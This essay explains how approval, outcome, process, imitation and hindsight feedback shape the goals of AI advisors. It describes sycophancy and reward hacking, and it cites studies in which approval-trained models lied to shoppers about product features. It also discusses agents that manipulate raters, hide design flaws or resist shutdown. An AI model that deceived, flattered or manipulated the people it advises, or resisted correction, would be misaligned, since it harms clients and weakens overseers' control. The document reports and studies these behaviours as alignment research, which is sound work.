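# Approval or results: how feedback shapes the goals of AI advisors

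## How AI advisors are trained and what each kind of feedback rewards

An AI advisor is a system whose advice, forecasts or recommendations people act on. The best-known examples are general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, which people consult about both work and private matters. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined a random sample of a million conversations with Claude and found that roughly 6% sought guidance on a personal decision, such as whether to take a job. Health and careers each accounted for about a quarter of these.

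A company that builds an AI advisor must decide what counts as good advice during training. It could score advice by what people think of it when they hear it, or by how things turn out after they follow it. It could also have someone check the reasoning, or have the system copy good human advisors. The choice matters because training strengthens any behaviour that scores well, including behaviour nobody had in mind when they chose the score.

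### From predicting text to giving advice

A language model first learns to predict text. Training uses a huge body of writing, mostly from the web, and adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next. The resulting model continues text, which is not the same as answering questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave such a model the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It answered George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. A model with further training named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

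OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this further training. It first fine-tunes the model on ideal responses written by people or by existing models, then applies reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, the company rates each one using a set of signals, and an update makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. The update is based on a number called the reward, and the person or model that scores the output is called the evaluator.

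The evaluator is often a model, since people cannot read every draft that training produces. In the standard recipe, as Lambert describes it, developers collect human comparisons between answers and train a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the kind of answer people preferred. This model then scores the drafts. Other developers have a model grade answers against written principles. When Anthropic wanted less flattery in relationship advice, it had Claude write two responses to each of many made-up scenarios, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they fitted the company's published account of how Claude should behave.

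Reinforcement learning comes from settings like games and robotics, where one action leads to another, and its usual objective adds up rewards over time:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, the rule the system uses to pick an action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$. The reward for that action is $r$, the number of steps is $T$, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Because the formula sums rewards over all steps, an action that earns nothing now can still become more likely if it leads to reward later.

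The horizon is how far into the future events can count towards the reward for a present action. Chatbots trained on human feedback usually have a very short one. Lambert notes that an episode often consists of one prompt, one answer and one score, though developers can also treat a long conversation as a single episode with many steps. Myopic training enforces a short horizon by reinforcing each action only by its own immediate reward. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) point out in *MONA* that this amounts to setting the discount factor $\gamma$ to zero. A longer horizon gives more room for influence. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, give the example of a recommender system, which cannot get a user addicted in one step but might do so over many.

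### Four signals

Approval feedback rewards advice for how good it seems to an evaluator before anyone knows its consequences. Examples include a thumbs-up at the end of a chat and the score of a reward model trained on such judgements. Its weakness, according to *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), is that the usefulness of advice depends mostly on what happens when someone acts on it. A person who rates the advice on the spot has to predict what will happen, and the advice itself can influence that prediction.

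Outcome feedback bases the reward on what happened after the advisor spoke or the client acted. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to forecasting. Each evening, the system gives a language model a batch of questions, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas on a given day will fall between 84 and 85°F. The model searches the web and gives a probability. The next evening, the system looks up what happened, assigns the rewards and updates the model. The forecast doesn't affect the weather, but clients act on most advice, so the advisor helps cause the result that determines its reward.

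Process feedback rewards each step of reasoning or action on its merits. In the strict form the judge never sees the results. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the contrast this way for a problem $x$, reasoning steps $z_1$ to $z_T$ and a final answer $y$:

$$R_{\text{out}} = \mathbf{1}\{y \text{ passes the check}\}, \qquad R_{\text{proc}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(x, z_{1:t})$$

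The first is 1 if the final answer is acceptable and 0 otherwise. The second is the sum of the scores for each step. The score for step $t$ depends only on the problem and on $z_{1:t}$, the steps up to and including step $t$.

In research on mathematical reasoning, such as *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), "outcome" usually means the final answer, which a program can check within seconds. For an advisor, the outcome is a later event in the world, which may take a year to arrive. The paper's process feedback was also looser than the strict form, because the annotators who marked the reasoning steps had a reference solution, which a panel judging a business decision would not have.

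Imitation trains the model to reproduce what human advisors said, without rewarding the effects of their advice. Training shows the model a human's answer and raises the probability of that text, token by token. With the other three kinds of feedback, the model drafts answers for someone to score.

These signals differ in who or what judges the advice and in whether later events can affect the reward. With outcome feedback, the reward depends entirely on a measurement of what happens after the advice is given. With approval feedback, the person who hears the advice, or a model standing in for them, scores it before its consequences occur. Process feedback is also scored in advance, but the judge examines the reasoning rather than reporting how the advice came across. Imitation requires only a text that somebody wrote earlier, with no judgment of the new answer.

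In hindsight feedback, an evaluator rates the advice, as with approval, but only after seeing its consequences. These may be real or, as Liang and colleagues propose, simulated by a model. If they are simulated, the rating depends on a prediction of what will happen rather than on what actually happens.

In practice, these kinds of feedback can mix more easily than their definitions suggest. A panel that knows how last year's advice worked out may let that affect its scores, so Farquhar and colleagues require that approval in their method not depend on the observed consequences of an action. They note that training can still reward making a human rater think an action will turn out well. If a panel judges reasoning carelessly, training can reward advice for pleasing the panel instead of for being well reasoned. Approval feedback can also reward longer-term effects if training adds up the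 ratings across a conversation, because an early answer can then earn credit for making the client rate later answers more generously.

Other writers group the signals differently: the research organisation Ought treats imitation as process-based training, and Uesato and colleagues likewise count copying human reasoning as process-based. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) imagines two ways to build an advisor for business decisions. One trains on business returns, which favours actions that look good in hindsight, and the other imitates actions that look good to a human supervisor beforehand. Imitation and panel ratings seem worth keeping apart, because a panel can give high marks to an answer that no human advisor would have written, whereas imitation can only pull the model towards what advisors did write.

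### An invented example

In an invented example, the owner of a profitable shop asks an advisor whether to open a second branch. The advisor drafts three answers. The first is an honest warning that the shop's sales would not cover a second rent. The second is a flattering yes that tells her she has a gift for retail and should go ahead. The third is a persuasive push that talks her out of the branch and into a safe venture she never wanted, such as a contract to stock office vending machines. Each answer gets an invented score from 0 to 10 under each signal.

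| Answer | Rating on the spot (approval) | Profit after a year (outcome) | Panel judging the reasoning before results are known (process) | Closeness to an experienced advisor's answer (imitation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest warning | 5 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Flattering yes | 9 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Persuasive push | 8 | 9 | 6 | 3 |

Approval ranks the flattering yes first. This is sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in all five of the AI assistants tested. Profit ranks the flattering yes last and the push for vending machines first, because the machines make money whether or not the owner cares about them. The panel and the experienced advisor both favour the warning. The panel gives the push 6 because it can see a decent argument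 in it, while the experienced advisor gives it 3 because an advisor who had listened to the owner would be unlikely to raise the idea.

Training can also strengthen answers that don't score highest in a column. Many reinforcement-learning methods compare each answer with the average for the same prompt and make the above-average ones more likely. The average on-the-spot rating is about 7.3, so approval feedback strengthens the persuasive push as well as the flattery. The average profit is 6, so outcome feedback at first strengthens the honest warning as well as the push. Once the model stops giving the flattering answer, the average profit rises above 7 and training starts to make the warning less likely too.

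Developers do mix reward signals, and OpenAI says that its set of signals and their relative weights shape the behaviour it gets at the end of training. If approval has a weight of $w$ and profit has the remaining $1-w$, the warning scores $7-2w$, the push $9-w$ and the flattery $2+7w$. The push beats the warning at every weight, and the flattery overtakes the push only when approval makes up more than seven eighths of the total. An equal blend of all four signals puts the warning narrowly first, with an average of 7 against 6.5 for the push.

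These numbers depend on some generous assumptions, mostly in the last two columns. They assume that the panel was hard to charm and that the experienced advisor was honest. If that advisor had made a living by telling shopkeepers what they hoped to hear, imitation would have favoured the flattering yes. The profit column arguably measures the wrong thing. If the owner rated the advice herself after a year of restocking vending machines, the push might score much lower.

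### Incentives and goals

The table shows only incentives, meaning the behaviour that the training signal would reward, whether or not the model learns it. Carroll and colleagues stress that a system may never act on an incentive, because it had too little data or training or settled on another strategy that worked tolerably well. Reinforcement learning cannot strengthen an answer that the model never drafts, so the 9 in the profit column has no effect if no draft mentions vending machines.

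A trained model's goal is what its behaviour tends to bring about across situations, including ones unlike training. Having a goal in this sense doesn't imply having feelings or desires. A model can earn full reward throughout training and still end up with a different goal from the one its designers meant to reward. The standard demonstration of this uses a video game.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, and the agent became good at reaching it. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged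 the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

The reward was correct, but the agent received the same reward for running right as for fetching the coin in every training level. It therefore had no reward-based reason to learn one over the other, and running right was apparently easier to learn. To check whether the agent was heading for the end wall instead, the researchers made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right.

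This failure differs from reward hacking, in which a system earns high reward in a way its designers would reject if they understood it. The CoinRun agent scored badly on the reward once the coin moved. The remedy is different too, and in this game it took little effort. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coin over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. Both remedies require someone to know which two things to separate in training, which is easier with a coin and a wall than with the many things that go together in good advice.

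A more recent experiment suggests that the order of training also matters. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach a coloured shape in a maze, most of them on one target and then a second. They then gave each agent mazes containing two objects and recorded which it reached first. A single score for each object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing, although training had not required consistent preferences. Shape generally mattered more than colour, and preferences from the first stage often survived the second. The agents were small networks in tiny mazes, so the results are weak evidence about chatbots. But chatbots are also trained in several stages, and an advisor that learns first from imitation and then from ratings could carry something over from the first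 stage.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) start from the coin example and point out that a language model may instead learn to track the grading itself. They call this reward-seeking, meaning that the model chooses its behaviour according to what it believes its grader rewards. How often training produces this rather than a simpler habit is in dispute.

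An advisor trained on ratings that clients give on the spot might have learned to agree with clients or to seek high ratings. Either goal would produce the same flattering agreement. Telling them apart requires a case where agreement doesn't earn high ratings, such as a client who gives top marks to advisors who contradict him. An advisor that had learned to agree would still agree with him and get a poor rating, while one that had learned to seek high ratings would contradict him.

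## The view that advisors should be rewarded for approval

Clients' immediate ratings can reward flattery, but approval can also mean a slower, better-informed judgement. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued for the slower kind in *Approval directed agents*, a 2014 essay that the website Arbital later carried, and in several sequels. He was writing about AI agents in general, and an advisor is an agent whose actions are the things it says.

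In most work on AI safety at the time, researchers assumed that advanced systems would pursue goals and studied how to make those goals agreeable to people. Christiano instead suggested building agents that take the action they estimate a human overseer would rate highest if he considered it at length. In the simplest version, the agent estimates how the overseer would rate each action on a scale from 0 to 1 if he understood the situation and had a few hours to think.

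The overseer is the evaluator, but he rarely has to rate anything because the agent works from a prediction of his ratings. This lets one person oversee many agents, and the prediction can assume more time and help than he would have for any real decision. However, the agent acts only on what looks good both to itself and to the overseer, so a chess program built this way would pass over a brilliant move that its overseer thought was a blunder. To address this, Christiano proposed having the overseer rate smaller decisions, such as which lines of play to explore, so that the whole system could become much smarter than the overseer.

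### Rating actions instead of futures

In *Abstract approval-direction*, one of the sequels, Christiano defined $V(a)$ as the extent to which the human operator would consider $a$ a good action, upon reflection. He compared an agent that maximises $V$ with one that maximises a utility function $U$, which scores the ways the world could turn out:

$$a_{\text{approval}} = \arg\max_a V(a), \qquad a_{\text{outcome}} = \arg\max_a \mathbb{E}\left[U(\omega)\mid a\right]$$

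Here $\arg\max$ picks the action with the highest value, $\omega$ is a possible future, and the expression on the right averages the scores of the futures that might follow action $a$, weighted by their probability. Consequences affect both agents' choices, since Christiano's overseer should give higher ratings to actions he expects to turn out better. But the approval-directed agent has no score of its own for the future, and the overseer's view of the consequences determines its choice.

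One claimed advantage of $V$ is that it is easier to define than $U$. Defining $U$ means saying how good whole futures are, including ones that span billions of years, and Christiano thought people would have to become radically wiser to do that. To rate an action well enough to guide an AI, an overseer needs to know everything the AI knows, but no more. He gave the example of a diamond hidden in one of two boxes. Suppose the AI's evidence makes box A 70% likely. An overseer with the same evidence would approve of choosing A, and an agent that wanted the diamond would choose it too. Even if the diamond turns out to be in B, A was the right choice given the evidence.

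The scoring needs care when the overseer knows more than the agent. In an example from the 2014 essay, an agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and that its overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer gives 1 to whichever action is really best and 0 to the others, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying off the bridge has 0.01, so the agent takes a 1% risk of disaster. Christiano proposed two fixes and thought the overseer should probably use both. The overseer can approve of crossing only when the agent knows that the bridge is safe. The overseer can also make the ratings reflect the stakes, for instance by giving 0 for driving onto a bridge that collapses and 0.995 for needlessly avoiding a sound one, which gives staying off the higher expected rating.

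### Correcting mistakes

Christiano also expected mistakes to be easier to fix in approval-directed agents. An AI with the wrong goal may never correct it, and has a reason to hide the problem from people who would fix it. An approval-directed agent looks for flaws in its own design if its overseer would approve of that. Even a bad overseer might do only limited damage. Christiano argued that an apathetic overseer who rates actions superficially gets a lackadaisical agent, not a hostile one, and would soon notice the mistake unless he had approved of hiding it.

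The same reasoning applies to switching an agent off. Suppose someone firmly tells an agent to shut down, and it calculates that it could serve its users better by continuing. An agent that maximises $U$ has a reason to resist. An approval-directed agent shuts down if its overseer would rate that higher, so it resists only if the overseer would approve of resistance after thinking about it. Christiano allowed that an overseer might make exceptions in extreme cases, but would take into account how much the agent really knew. Researchers call this openness to correction corrigibility.

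In another essay, on Arbital, Christiano grouped approval-directed agents with systems that imitate their users and called them all "act-based". He compared the possible interpretations of human preferences to a landscape where a massive crater of good-enough behaviour surrounds the right interpretation. An agent that lands anywhere in the crater will ask people what to do and avoid manipulating them, which eventually leads it to the right interpretation. He thought the crater was hard to miss, because an agent with even the vaguest understanding of people could predict that they would not approve of an action that kills them.

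These agents have only as much foresight as their users. Christiano saw this as their main drawback and, in some sense, as the reason they are robust, since an agent won't take an action unless people can understand how it helps them. Users' understanding therefore can't fall too far behind the AI's. He thought it would be fine for a person to need a few days to evaluate a decision that the AI makes in seconds, and users could get help from other AI systems or delegate to people they trust. But an advisor rewarded for approval would withhold correct advice if its overseer would reject it even after careful study.

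### Considered approval and a thumbs-up

Most ratings of chatbots fall well short of the judgement Christiano had in mind. A busy user spends a few seconds on a thumbs-up and may know much less than the model about the subject. The shopkeeper who asked about a second branch gave the flattering yes a 9. If she spent an afternoon going over her accounts with someone who could explain them, she would learn that her sales wouldn't cover a second rent, and she would probably lower her rating. So evidence that quick ratings encourage sycophancy counts against approval feedback as companies often collect it, but much less against approval on reflection.

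Besides the differences in time and information, an approval-directed agent has less reason to influence its judge. Suppose flattery puts a client in such a good mood that she rates every answer, say, 0.2 higher.

| Client's mood | Her rating of flattery | Her rating of an honest warning |
|---|---|---|
| Before any flattery | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| After flattery | 0.7 | 0.8 |

An advisor that maximises the rating it receives will flatter her, because flattery improves her mood and earns 0.7, while the warning leaves her mood unchanged and earns 0.6. An approval-directed advisor predicts what mood she will be in and compares how she would rate both answers in that mood. She would rate the warning 0.1 higher in either mood, so the advisor gains nothing by improving her mood.

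Ordinary training on ratings works like the first advisor, because the person who scores the flattery has just read it. Christiano acknowledged that training on human judgements creates an incentive to manipulate those judgements. He pointed out that this incentive operates only when people see a proposed action, not when the agent carries it out, but that merely viewing an action could still distort someone's judgement. He added that some safety researchers considered this a deal-breaker.

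Christiano's point offers less protection to people evaluating an advisor than to people evaluating a robot. They can review a description of a robot's plan without experiencing the plan, but they have to read a persuasive message to review it. MONA, the training method from Farquhar and colleagues, formalises part of Christiano's idea by rewarding each step only with approval given in advance, but a persuasive message may need only one step.

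### Overseers who know less than the agent

The diamond example assumes that the overseer knows whatever the agent knows. An advisor that has studied every lease in town could leave out the clause that ruins a plan, and the client might still approve after days of thought. Christiano's answer was to give the overseer AI help. In a more concrete version of his scheme, the agent carries out most of its actions without review, but a small share go to a human operator, who scores each from −1 to 1. The operator consults AI assistants that work on the same principle and look for faults in the proposal. People could then use each generation of assistants to oversee a slightly more capable successor. The methods he developed for this are called iterated distillation and amplification, or IDA.

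Assistants can expose a false claim, but they are less useful against a threat to the operator or an attack on her computer. Christiano at first recommended passing every answer through a slightly less intelligent filter. He dropped the idea because the stronger systems might find ways to communicate with the filter, and its limitations would then guarantee nothing. If the ratings serve as training data, someone also has to take the time to reflect, and Christiano had in mind something like a week of work with AI assistants. He called it a big open question whether that would leave a person well enough informed.

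Steven Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, doubts that any of these methods would work very well. He imagines that an AI inventing nanotechnology considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". Today's overseer cannot rate that plan because he does not know what the words mean. Business advice is seldom that obscure, so an advisor to shopkeepers might get by with a fairly ordinary overseer for some time.

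### Whether small errors stay small

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubted the argument about the crater. In Christiano's summary of the objection, an AI that predicts people might learn that they approve of whatever maximises "utility", but with a slightly wrong notion of utility. It might then kill its users because doing so maximises utility under that notion. Christiano thought any person would find this a comically bad prediction of what people approve of, and that a capable AI could easily tell that the prediction was at least uncertain.

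In an exchange at the end of 2015, Yudkowsky argued that a mistake can be obvious to a person and still be reasonable given the AI's data. He imagined ten barrels that a person can look into and an AI cannot. The first nine hold red balls, and each time the person says "red". The tenth holds white balls, but the AI has only the person's nine earlier answers to go on, so it predicts "red" again.

He also worried about things people say only occasionally. Suppose a person would raise a vital objection at least once in a hundred rounds of instructions. In any single round, the best guess is that she won't, so an AI that guesses this way every round will miss the objection.

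Christiano expected errors like these, but he thought they would look like ordinary mistakes rather than the intelligent pursuit of an alien goal. His 2014 essay also suggested, as a precaution, that when the stakes are high the overseer should sometimes approve only of being consulted, even if the agent has predicted his wishes correctly. An agent that learns this will also ask when it is wrongly confident.

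Much of the disagreement was about how well an AI could learn what its user would approve of. In another discussion on Arbital, Christiano considered a user who tells an AI to "paint all the cars pink". The AI would treat this as evidence about which steps she would approve of. She wants the cars painted but would reject a plan with huge side effects, and he hoped the AI could learn both. Yudkowsky didn't expect such things to be easy to learn. Christiano's position seems strongest for gross harms. Almost any model of a shopkeeper will predict that she doesn't want her shop burned down, but it takes a much better model to predict whether, on reflection, she would thank an advisor for steering her into vending machines.

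### Searching for a high score

Yudkowsky also worried that, even if its predictions are accurate, an agent that searches hard for the most approved proposal may find an extreme one that its overseer would approve of by mistake. Ryan Carey made a similar point in a comment on Christiano's essay. He wrote that actions close to good ones may well be good too if an agent samples from the sorts of things people do, but that an agent that optimises can end up at unforeseen extremes.

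The risk of choosing a harmful answer depends on how many answers an advisor searches. Suppose, for illustration, that one possible answer in a million is harmful and still gets top marks from the evaluator. An advisor that picks the best of ten drafts will almost never find one. An advisor that searches a billion answers will find about a thousand, and if honest answers rarely get top marks, it will probably choose one of the harmful ones.

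IssaRice's *Possibility of act-based agents* collects several versions of the objection that an approval-directed agent may still be goal-directed, because it picks the action with the highest score. Christiano responded by applying approval to the agent's thinking as well as its actions. An overseer would disapprove of thinking aimed at finding errors in his ratings, so an agent that needed approval for every internal step would not look for them. A critic whom IssaRice quotes answers that, until someone writes down the mathematics of what such an agent does instead of maximising, it may turn out to be a maximiser too.

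Christiano thought this was probably the most important open question about his proposal, and guessed that the answer would depend on how AI developed. Developers now mostly score a model's outputs, which gives an overseer little say over the steps that lead to them. In his 2014 essay, Christiano was pessimistic about methods that select agents purely by their behaviour. He wrote that agents that maximise reported approval in tests may not do so elsewhere, just as humans don't reliably maximise their reproductive fitness. He later came to think that such methods could probably produce approval-directed agents, though he had not yet worked out how.

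### Approval as a human motive

Byrnes came back to the idea because people seem to do something like it. He borrows a framing from the researcher Abram Demski. If an agent maximises the output of a human's evaluation, it will deceive or manipulate the human to raise it. If the human's current self evaluates the agent's plans instead, a plan to brainwash her scores badly, because she judges it before it has had any effect.

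Byrnes gives the human example of Alex, who takes pride in his honesty and greatly admires someone who values honesty. Alex would love this person's approval and could get it by a trick. But when he considers the trick, he imagines what his idol would think of it, and the plan immediately seems appalling. Byrnes concedes that Alex may go ahead anyway if other motives outweigh this one.

In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), Byrnes attributes this to "Approval Reward", a hypothesised part of the brain's reward system. It makes people feel good when someone they are dealing with seems pleased with them, or when they imagine that others would be. It therefore responds to plans and thoughts as well as events. For example, someone saving up for a car feels proud today, three months before they can buy it.

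Byrnes thinks that rating an AI's behaviour would not create the same motive. If a robot's owner secretly pressed a reward button whenever she noticed it following the rules, he expects that the robot would come to want to be noticed following them. It would also have an underlying tendency to deceive, and would take no pride in following the rules. He says that reinforcement-learning agents will lack Approval Reward unless programmers put it into the reward function, and that nobody yet knows how to do this.

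Language models, which give most AI advice today, are a less clear case. They learn from human writing, so they show some of the behaviour that Approval Reward produces in people. Optimists find this encouraging, while pessimists think the behaviour is fake or brittle and will break down as models become more powerful. Byrnes takes no side, because he doesn't expect language models to lead to artificial general intelligence. If the optimists are right, much of a chatbot's honesty comes from imitating human writing, and ratings may explain less of it.

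Byrnes's 2026 essay offers no plan for building an approval-directed agent. An AI may need to evaluate billions or trillions of plans, far more than a person could review, so a learned copy of the overseer would have to evaluate them instead. Byrnes does not know how to keep the copy faithful, or how it could judge ideas that the overseer doesn't understand. Even in people, the imagined judge can change. One reader of his 2025 essay said he had replaced the person whose approval he imagined with a fictional character he chose, and then felt proud of doing things for selfish benefit.

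## The view that advisors should be rewarded for how their advice turns out

The opposing view is that the evaluator should wait to see how advice turns out before rating it, because even a careful overseer who rates it in advance has to guess. After a year the shopkeeper will know whether the second branch covers its rent, and her advisor cannot change that result by praising her.

Waiting for results also lets training reward advice that nobody recognised as good at the time. A chess program trained on results will keep playing the brilliant move that Christiano's overseer mistook for a blunder, as long as the move wins games. An advisor trained on the accounts of thousands of shops could learn things about retail that no evaluator knows.

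### The forecast inside a rating

Liang and colleagues, who pointed out that an on-the-spot rating depends on a prediction, turn the point into two definitions. Let $EU(s)$ be the utility that a client can expect after the conversation if the world is in state $s$. Then

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}\left[EU(s)\right], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\left[EU(s)\right]$$

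Here $b$ is what the client believes about the world after talking to the advisor, and $P$ is what a separate model of the world predicts. The advisor can change $b$ by what it tells her, but it can't change $P$ if the world model isn't given the conversation.

Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and a set with an incomplete label has a 20% chance of having it. A suitable set is worth 1 to her, an unsuitable one −1, and leaving without a television 0. If the chatbot tells her the true odds, she expects −0.6 from buying the set, so she leaves and gets 0. If the chatbot assures her that the set has 8K, she might be 95% sure of it and expect 0.9, so she buys it. The lie therefore has a foresight value of 0.9, compared with 0 for the truth, but its hindsight value is −0.6 on average, because the set is no more likely to have 8K than before.

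Liang and colleagues also calculate a limit on the error from looking only $N$ steps ahead. If the reward at each step can vary by at most $R$, and later rewards are discounted by a factor of $\gamma$ per step, stopping after $N$ steps changes the comparison between two advisors by at most $\gamma^{N+1}R/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $R = 1$, this limit is 9 for an evaluator who sees no consequences, 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. The calculation assumes that the evaluator judges what she has seen without bias, though with some random error.

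### Simulated hindsight

Giving people bad advice and waiting to see how it harmed them would be slow and hard to justify. Liang and colleagues therefore used a model to simulate the consequences, a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). They trained two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, to give advice on choosing products, restaurants and online courses. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the client.

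The client had one firm requirement and could pick one of three options or none. The advisor saw a table with the price and eight features of each option, while the client had to ask about the features. Some entries in the table were blank, and the honest answer to a question about those was "I don't know." After talking to the chatbots of two competing businesses, the simulated client chose the service she preferred, and these choices became the training signal. In the approval version, she chose right after the conversations. In the main hindsight version, she chose after learning whether her purchase met her requirement.

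The researchers scored the trained advisors on a measure of utility not used in training. A client who bought nothing got 0, and one who bought something unsuitable got −1. A client who bought something suitable got the lowest suitable price divided by the price she paid. If two televisions had 8K resolution, at \$1,438 and \$1,860, buying the cheaper one scored 1 and buying the more expensive one 0.77.

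Those prices come from one of the test conversations. The third set cost \$1,010, and its listing gave no resolution. The approval-trained advisor told the customer that this set had 8K, and she bought it. The hindsight-trained advisor recommended the \$1,438 set. In another test, none of the three sets had 8K. The approval-trained advisor claimed that two of them did, while the hindsight-trained advisor said that none did.

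On a scale from −1 to 1, simulated shoppers gave the approval-trained Llama-2 an average rating of 0.97, but their average utility was −0.71, worse than if they had bought nothing. Training with hindsight lowered the rating to 0.41 and raised utility to 0.18. In these tests, the advisor kept writing new answers during training for a reward model to score. When the advisor instead learned from a fixed set of comparisons, approval training did less harm, and utility was −0.51. This suggests that the lying gets worse as training optimizes for approval more effectively. Approval training also raised ratings and lowered utility for advice about restaurants and courses, while hindsight training raised utility in both.

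### The study with people

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online and gave each one shopping task, with a chatbot based on Llama-3-8B. Half used the approval-trained version and half used the hindsight-trained version. Participants could ask about the feature they needed, ask about the price or make a decision, and then rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers next learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it. The researchers calculated the regret rate from those choices.

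| Measure | Approval-trained | Hindsight-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Rating on the spot | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A company that looked only at the first row would have had no reason to prefer the honest advisor. People who gave the hindsight-trained chatbot higher immediate ratings also tended to get higher utility, but the researchers found no significant relationship for the approval-trained chatbot.

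Participants earned \$1.10 for about five minutes and weren't spending their own money on a television. The lies also concerned features that a buyer can check on opening the box. Advice about opening a second branch is harder to judge in hindsight, since a shopkeeper whose branch fails may blame the weather or roadworks.

The effects of training carried over modestly to other tasks. Llama-3-8B was trained only on shopping and was then given several standard tests of honesty. Its accuracy at spotting made-up answers was 57% before training, 50% after approval training and 58% after hindsight training. Its average scores on a broader set of tests for false statements were 0.44, 0.43 and 0.50 respectively. A measure of how far its answers shifted with the user's stated preferences changed little, from 0.685 before training to 0.700 with approval and 0.667 with hindsight. Hindsight training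 seems to have improved the model's factual accuracy more than its resistance to agreeing with people.

### What a simulation leaves in place

The method uses a model to stand in for people. To test the model, Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of ten scenarios, and the majority preferred the same shop as the model in all ten. The simulator also didn't have to be very good, since utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12 when they used the small advisor's own model to simulate outcomes. But outcomes are easy to simulate when a shop comes with a table of features. The advisor can't influence the forecast, so it has no incentive to distort it, but a mistaken forecast can still lead to bad advice. If the simulator wrongly predicted that second branches usually succeed, training would reward the advisor for recommending them.

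Hindsight also shows only how the client's chosen option turned out. In one failure the researchers report, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two qualified, at \$950 and \$770. The hindsight-trained advisor told her that only the \$950 model met her requirement, and she bought it. The racks adjusted, so she had no reason to complain. Most real clients are in her position, because someone who takes one job never finds out how the other would have gone.

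The reward in RLHS is still a rating. The client who gives it has both read the advice and seen the result, so an advisor could gain by charming her into forgiving a bad outcome. Because later events affect the score, training can also reward a plan that works for reasons the evaluator never understood. Farquhar and colleagues exclude observed consequences from their ratings for this reason.

### Learning from real events

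Training on real events can do without the rating. Forecasting is the simplest case, since the advice is a single number. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, gave a model with 14 billion parameters questions from the prediction market Polymarket, along with news headlines from before the date of each forecast. The model answered with a probability $p$. Its reward was $-(p-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If the event's true probability is $q$, the average reward is

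$$\mathbb{E}\left[-(p-y)^2\right] = -(p-q)^2 - q(1-q)$$

The last term doesn't depend on the forecast, so the model does best by setting $p$ equal to $q$. When the true probability is 70%, a forecast of 70% scores −0.21 on average and a forecast of 100% scores −0.30. A client who likes confident advisors might well rate the 100% forecast higher.

The Brier score is the squared error averaged over many questions. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Turtel and colleagues began with 10,000 market questions, then added 100,000 that a program had generated. They trained the model on each question only once, in date order, because repeating questions taught it the answers instead of how to forecast.

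In a later paper, *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a larger model, Qwen3-32B, on 5,120 questions generated from news. They used a logarithmic score, which also rewards honest probabilities but punishes confident mistakes more heavily. A separate model looked up the outcomes without seeing the forecasts. Its errors could add noise to the reward, but the forecaster could not get a better score by being persuasive.

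| Training | Test questions | Brier score before | Brier score after | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, 2025 | 1,265 from Polymarket | 0.215 | 0.190 | OpenAI's o1: 0.202; market prices: 0.151 |
| Turtel and colleagues, 2026 | 293 from the forecasting site Metaculus | 0.247 | 0.179 | Qwen3-235B: 0.211 |
| Turtel and colleagues, 2026 | 500 generated from news | 0.243 | 0.198 | Qwen3-235B: 0.226 |

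In both papers, a trained model beat a much larger one that had no such training. The gains look smaller compared with the 0.25 that a forecaster gets by always answering 50%, which Qwen3-32B had barely beaten at the start. The 0.190 also comes from combining seven forecasts for each question. But the models' probabilities did move closer to how often events actually happened. For Qwen3-32B, the average gap fell from 22 percentage points to 10 on the Metaculus questions, and from 17 to 6 on the others.

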